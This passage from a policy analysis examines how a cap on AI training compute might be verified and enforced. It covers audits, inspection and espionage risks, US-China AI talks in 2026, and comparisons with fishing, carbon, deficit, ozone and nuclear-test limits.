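1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

If it accounts for only 1 percent, the chance falls to about 26 percent. Frequent reports would raise the odds over time if the auditor recognises the work when it appears in the sample. That may be difficult, since Dean and Larsen concede that capabilities research is hard to distinguish from other research.

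They believe that basic audits would not be reliable enough if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough to check how a company divides its compute, but much less useful for enforcing a cap. If the 6 percent applies to all of a company's compute, the error for a company with a million H100-equivalents would be 60,000 chips. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips could perform 10^25 operations in about five days.

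The reports would still help a later treaty by giving companies and auditors experience and inspectors records to start from. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the figures first under California's SB 53 and later in companies' financial statements. Investors who relied on false figures could then presumably sue without an AI regulator having to act. The reports would be less help with military projects. As with other audits, much would depend on who chose and paid the auditor.

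### Secrets exposed by verification

Daley's War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative* (2026) examines how the risk of spying by inspectors would affect an AI agreement between the United States and China. In his example, each government would have to declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. This is weaker than a cap because neither government would have to give up any runs.

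Inspections under a compute cap could get stuck in a cycle of distrust. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which makes it harder for the other country to be sure of compliance. Opponents of the agreement in that country cite the remaining doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology may not break the cycle, because software that finds a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from the data.

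The MIRI draft contains this trade-off in two places. It reasonably allows less intrusive inspections at data centres that matter for national security, but a government might choose one of those for a secret training run. It also gives the United States and China all the information that the technical body collects. A European developer would have to let inspectors from its two strongest foreign competitors examine its code and data. The draft forbids the inspectors to take data away, but they could still remember what they saw.

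Governments would have to decide how much doubt is acceptable, because measurement cannot settle that question. They would need to specify how small an undeclared run the system must detect, how quickly and with what probability. Daley recalls that opponents of a complete nuclear test ban pointed to ways of muffling an underground explosion. Muffling was possible, but its practical importance depended on assumptions about geology and engineering, and each side chose the assumptions that supported its case. An official who disliked a compute cap could similarly present every imaginable form of cheating as proof that the whole agreement was unverifiable.

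Daley recommends that experts from both countries test monitoring systems together before their governments take firm positions. They would agree in advance on what kind of cheating to test for, then measure how much of it a system detects and how much other information it reveals. The first tests could be unofficial. Scientists did similar work on detecting nuclear tests for about twenty years before it became part of a treaty, and AI experts would have to work much faster.

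He also stresses that a warning must come before the developer has finished and copied the model. This favours continuous monitoring over inspections after the fact, although it exposes more information. He doubts that a government would accept even mutual warning if it expected a lasting advantage from being first, and a cap would be a much larger concession.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

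The United States and China opened a dialogue on AI in autumn 2026, but the announced topics do not include a cap on training compute. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other.

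In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also warned against illusions about their differences. Shared tests could eventually help inspectors judge models under a treaty, but exchanging good practices does not oblige either government to stop training a model.

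Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. In the Chinese account, Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Both accounts appear in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding on military decisions is not in any written statement from the talks. The understanding covers how armed forces use AI and would not limit the size of the models either country trains.

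Trump also said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he added that the technology needed careful watching. As far as public reports show, neither government had accepted a limit on AI development by early December. The warning channel may still be useful, because rivals in arms control have often started by communicating and exchanging information. The MIRI draft includes a similar gradual route.

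Chips would probably be part of any serious negotiation. Bessent said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, though VOA reports that the United States allows some sales under licence, such as those of Nvidia's H200. Access to better chips is one of the few things the United States could offer China in return for accepting a cap and foreign inspectors. But every chip sold would add to the compute China could use if it later left the agreement, so American officials would probably want the inspections to work before they allowed the sales.

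## What made caps hold, compared across the cases

The table compares the older limits by who controlled each step of enforcement. Fishing and the carbon market have several rows because their rules differed by place or period. The table omits Brazil and Argentina because their inspectors verify peaceful use rather than compliance with a maximum quantity.

| Limit | Who sets the number | Who measures | Who declares a breach | What follows | Did it hold? |
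|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic whaling, to 1971 | Member states, jointly | Each state's own inspectors | The same state | Token fines or none | No. Hidden catches, and a limit above scientific advice |
| EU fish quotas | Ministers | National authorities | European Commission | Deductions from later quotas | Partly. Totals averaged 20% above the advice in 2001–2015 |
| US federal fisheries, under the 2006 law | Fishery councils, below a scientific ceiling | Federal and state agencies | Federal agency and councils | Early closure or a lower limit next year | Mostly. Within the limit for 91% of stocks in 2024 |
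| Mackerel, since 2010 | Each coastal state | Each coastal state | Nobody, until other states acted against Russia in 2026 | Nothing for most states | No. Catches averaged 39% above the advice |
| EU budget deficits | EU treaties | National statistics offices, checked by Eurostat | Finance ministers | A fine, never yet imposed for a deficit | In 64% of yearly results, 1998–2019 |
| Carbon market, 2005–2007 | National governments, after Commission review | Verifiers whom companies pay | National authorities | Fixed fine plus the missing permits | Companies complied, but governments issued too many permits |
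| Carbon market, since 2013 | EU law | Verifiers whom companies pay | National authorities | Fixed fine plus the missing permits | Yes, though for years the cap required little |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Treaty members, jointly | Governments, and scientists who sample the air | Meeting of all members | Aid, cautions, possible trade limits | Mostly. Large unreported CFC-11 production after 2012 |
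| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | The two rivals | Each rival's seismometers | Each rival for itself | The other may resume large tests | Apparently yes |

No single feature explains every row, because a cap can fail either when people exceed it or when it is set too high. Better inspection would have exposed the hidden Soviet catches but done little for mackerel, where the quotas were too high.

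### Setting the total

The carbon market provides the best evidence that the parties bound by a cap should not set its total. The companies, the verifiers and the method of enforcement stayed much the same after 2012, but governments lost the power to issue extra permits to their own industries. American fisheries improved after a similar change, when Congress barred the fishery councils from setting catch limits above the level their scientists recommended.

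The nuclear test limit is the main counterexample, since the two governments it bound chose the number themselves and still obeyed it. But they chose a limit that suited their weapons programmes. Outside control of the number seems mainly to keep it strict. It does not make governments obey, since EU governments repeatedly exceeded a deficit limit that none of them could change alone.

### Measuring compliance

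Independent measurement helped the ozone treaty most, because scientists could detect the unreported CFC-11 without permission from the country it came from. Emissions fell within about a year of the first published evidence.

In 2003, the other finance ministers had accurate figures on Germany and France but declined to act on them. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom describe a similar problem with the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships in the 1920s. One Japanese and one Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, but domestic politics also discouraged it from responding to those that officials knew about or suspected.

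Outside measurement seems necessary wherever violators can hide a breach, but someone still has to act on the results. The carbon market appears to work even though companies pay their own verifiers, probably because the authorities can also check reported emissions against fuel invoices.

### Penalties without a new decision

Automatic penalties worked best in the carbon market. The EU's 2011 deficit reform, which let fines stand unless ministers rejected them, did worse because officials first had to judge whether a government had done enough.

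The World Trade Organization (WTO) had made the same kind of change in the 1990s. Under the previous trade agreement, either side in a dispute could block a ruling, and members formally authorised retaliation only once. Under WTO rules, approval is automatic unless every member objects, including the state that won the case. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the deeper trade commitments of that period without this protection. But the United States later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and after 2019 a losing state could stall a case by appealing to a body that could not hear it. As with the EU's deficit rules, a government that could not stop the penalty could still interfere with an earlier step.

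The test limit had no formal penalty and apparently held, so an automatic penalty is not essential when each side has enough to lose from the other's response to a breach. Automatic penalties matter more when the people responsible for punishing a breach are reluctant to do so, as with deficit limits.

### Monitors who answer to the other users

Mutual inspection seems to work when a breach by one side hurts the other, as with nuclear tests. It seems to work poorly when both sides gain from the same breach, as Japan and the Soviet Union did in whaling.

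The political economist Elinor Ostrom reached a related conclusion about much smaller groups, such as villages that share a forest, a fishing ground or an irrigation system. Many economists had expected such groups to ruin the resource unless an outsider imposed rules, because each user gains by taking more, and anyone who writes or enforces rules does unpaid work for everyone else. Ostrom's chapter in Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009) summarises the evidence that some groups, though not all, overcome these obstacles. Their members write rules, obey them as long as they believe most others do, watch one another, and punish offenders at their own expense. In laboratory experiments, people overused a shared resource when they acted anonymously and could not communicate, but not when they could talk face to face.

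In 1990 Ostrom listed eight design principles that long-lasting arrangements tended to share. One is that the people who monitor the resource are users themselves or answer to the users. Another is that penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) compared the principles with 77 cases drawn from 91 studies. At least twice as many cases supported each principle as contradicted it.

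Cox and colleagues relied on each study's own judgement of whether a community had succeeded, so their result is only as reliable as those judgements. The statistical support was also weakest for the eighth principle, that large systems should organise their rules in layers, with small groups nested inside bigger ones. National regulators working under a treaty would be organised this way.

Soviet whaling inspectors answered to the ministry that ran the fleets, but not to the other users of the whales, who bore much of the harm from the inspectors' leniency. A national compute regulator would be in the same position, because it would answer to only one of the states that share the risk. Ostrom's findings support having monitors who answer to all of those states, and give little support to leaving each state to monitor itself.

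### Cheap compliance

States comply most readily when compliance costs them little. CFCs are the best example, since most users could switch to substitutes and a fund paid much of the extra cost in developing countries. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of two decades of research, reports that some scholars call a problem "benign" when governments want the same outcome, and that some consider ozone benign for the European Community.

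American fishing crews are the main exception to this explanation. A lower limit or an early closure immediately costs them income, yet catches of most stocks stay within the limit. The councils could not ignore the ceiling because Congress had written it into law.

Legal scholars and political scientists have argued since the 1990s about what a high rate of compliance proves. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally try to keep their treaties because following a rule saves officials from repeatedly recalculating their interests, governments negotiate terms they can live with, and they feel some obligation to obey what they have signed. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can prove this assumption statistically. They think states usually fall short because the wording is unclear, they lack money or trained staff, or large economic changes take time. They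 therefore trust clear rules and practical help more than sanctions, which are expensive and difficult to organise.

Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully met their duty to report their CFC consumption each year. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical assistance.

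Downs and colleagues reply that good compliance without punishment may show only that a treaty was undemanding. States choose which treaties to sign, and most treaties ask for little more than the signatories would have done anyway. They compare this to a school orchestra that stops rehearsing, which may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. They call the size of the change a treaty requires its depth, and argue that deeper treaties need stronger punishments.

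In one model, two countries each start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if each country threatens to suspend cooperation for two periods after a violation. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat of ending cooperation permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general pattern is plausible for any agreement in which each side gains by cheating while the other complies.

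Downs and colleagues count the Montreal Protocol among the shallow treaties, citing research that countries were already prepared to make most of the agreed cuts. That is fair for the early years, but less so for the complete phase-out, which was expensive enough that Russia and some Chinese manufacturers violated it.

The whaling records also support Downs and colleagues. In a footnote, Chayes and Chayes write that the members of the whaling convention "complied fully" with their quotas and that whale populations crashed because the quotas were too high. Their article appeared in spring 1993, and that November Yablokov revealed the Soviet falsification. They were largely right that the quotas were too high, but they misjudged compliance because they relied on the catches that governments reported. Compliance with other treaties may also look good because the evidence for it comes from governments'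 own reports.

Governments may even prefer weak penalties. Downs and colleagues suggest that leaders who sign trade agreements want a punishment large enough to prevent constant cheating but small enough to let them cheat when a domestic industry demands protection. The EU's deficit fines fit this description. Finance ministers agreed to a penalty that any of their countries might have to pay, and the fine proposed for Bulgaria is less than a hundredth of its excess spending.

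A compute cap low enough to matter would be a very deep agreement, because the leading states would give up models they would otherwise have trained. Some smaller states might break the cap because they lacked the capacity to enforce it, such as staff who could find and register chips, and they would benefit from the help that Chayes and Chayes recommend. The United States and China would have the necessary staff, so if either failed to enforce the cap, the more likely reason would be that it wanted a model that exceeded it.

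### What studies of many treaties found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of quantitative evaluations of treaties. Hoffman writes on Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 evaluations, then used the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.

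For these other subjects, the researchers compared four optional treaty features: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, that only enforcement was associated with better results. They define enforcement as measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's governing bodies.

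The finding agrees with Downs and colleagues, but governments may add sanctions mainly to treaties they already intend to obey, which would make the sanctions look more effective than they are. The poor result for transparency is harder to reconcile with the ozone case, where outside measurement exposed a breach. One possible reason for the difference is that transparency under most treaties means governments reporting on themselves. The review also left out agreements between only two countries, such as the nuclear test limit, so its results are more informative about a worldwide cap than about a bargain between the United States and China.

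The nine rows above are a much smaller sample, chosen for variety. They help show the different ways a cap can fail but give little evidence of how often each occurs. Five features that can each be present or absent combine in 32 ways, so nine rows are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature. Several causes also changed at once, as in 1972, when whaling got both foreign observers and looser size limits.

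Two other gaps probably make caps look more effective than they are. A limit that everyone broke in secret would count as a success, as the limits on Antarctic whaling largely did until 1993. The table also includes only limits that governments adopted, not those they rejected because compliance would have been too burdensome. The most useful comparisons are of one system before and after a reform, as in the carbon market, because the industry and the governments stay the same.

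### What is easier with compute

Advanced AI chips come from a few manufacturers, the largest training runs need big sites, and few companies can afford them. Ostrom's chapter cites research finding that coastal fishers organised themselves better when they had the right to keep others out. Chip-producing countries could exclude states that ignored a compute cap, whereas whaling nations had no comparable way to keep a cheating fleet out of the Antarctic.

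Downs and colleagues describe a change in the rules for oil tankers that suggests how regulators could use this advantage. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but ships discharged between 3 and 30 times the legal amount. A new agreement then required tankers to carry ballast water, which keeps an empty ship stable, in separate tanks so that it no longer mixed with oil left in the cargo tanks. Inspectors could check for the tanks in port. A ship without the right certificate could lose access to the port or be detained, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and left less room for cargo.

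Counting chips is easier than checking what they have computed, just as inspecting a tanker's tanks in port is easier than catching it discharging oil at sea. But a registered chip can still be used in an illegal training run, whereas separate ballast tanks remove much of the reason to discharge oily water. Limiting the size of unmonitored clusters comes closer to the effect of separate tanks, because a small cluster would need years to reach a high compute total.

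Having few firms is a mixed blessing, because a national authority can watch a handful of developers more easily than it can fine them.

### What is harder with compute

Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits. Many American communities are content if drivers average about ten miles an hour over the limit, and most treaties can likewise survive some violations. Even the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived when the Soviet Union built a radar station in a prohibited location, because one radar did not change the military balance. A single illegal training run might change that balance, and nobody could reliably undo it.

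American fisheries stay within their limits for 91 percent of stocks, which is among the best results in the table. Suppose that 20 developers a year were able to exceed a compute cap, and that each independently complied with a probability of 91 percent. The chance of a year without any breach would be

0.91^20 ≈ 0.15

or about 15 percent. Real developers would not decide independently, but a rate of compliance that protects most fish stocks would clearly be too low if one breach could do lasting harm.

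A compute cap would also go out of date within a year or two, while the EU's deficit limit has stayed the same for more than thirty years. Chayes and Chayes point out that many treaties let members change technical rules by vote, usually with a special majority. The International Civil Aviation Organization can update its operating and safety rules this way. But such treaties often let a state opt out of a change, as the whaling convention did, and a developer's home government would have a strong reason to opt out of a lower cap.

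For a private firm, the gain from a breach may exceed any fine that a regulator would impose. For a state, the main punishment is the loss of the agreement itself. Let B be what a state gains each year from a cap that holds, G its one-off gain from breaking the cap, and d the weight it gives to next year's benefits compared with this year's. If a breach would end the agreement permanently, a state that considers only these gains complies as long as

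G < B × d ÷ (1 − d)

Downs and colleagues set the discount factor d at 0.95 in their tariff model, which means a state complies unless the gain from cheating is more than 19 times the yearly benefit of the cap. But a government that expects one side to win the AI race within three years will count only about three years of lost benefits. Cheating is then worthwhile once the gain exceeds about 2.7 times the yearly benefit. Such a government will probably also put a very high value on the gain from cheating.

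The United States and China hold most of the capacity for large training runs, and no institution has authority over both. The carbon and fishery caps had a higher authority behind them, since the European Commission could reject Estonia's plan for carbon permits and Congress could bind the fishery councils. Only the nuclear test limit had to work between two countries with no authority above them, and by the time it applied, neither had much use for larger tests.

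Needing only two states to agree on the main terms helps somewhat. Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to have larger effects, and Downs and colleagues observe that demanding agreements often have few members. But the United States and China would also need cooperation from the countries that make advanced chips and the machines used to produce them, above all Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

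### Features that would still work

Outside measurement also matters for compute caps, and is more urgent there, because inspectors have to detect a run before it ends. Rivals could supply some of the inspectors, and countries without a leading developer could supply others.

The carbon market's falling cap would also work fairly well for compute, provided that a technical body can correct the schedule within fixed bounds. The limit would then keep tightening during a deadlock. States should have no right to opt out of a reduction, although a determined state could still leave the treaty.

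Automatic consequences remain useful if they prevent a run instead of punishing it later. Deliveries of new chips could depend on regular confirmation from inspectors, so that a government that obstructed the inspectors would lose its supply without a vote. This would not stop a state from using chips it already had, unless those chips needed a licence that other states could refuse to renew.

Ostrom's graduated penalties would suit smaller offences, such as a late chip inventory or a broken seal. Inspectors could respond to the first offence with a warning and the next with tighter monitoring, without provoking a crisis. A large forbidden training run needs a different response, because the developer would already have the model by the second offence.

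Payments could still attract countries that do not expect to lead the field. For the United States and China, obeying a cap would be a small sacrifice only if each believed that the other was obeying too and that racing ahead would endanger both countries.
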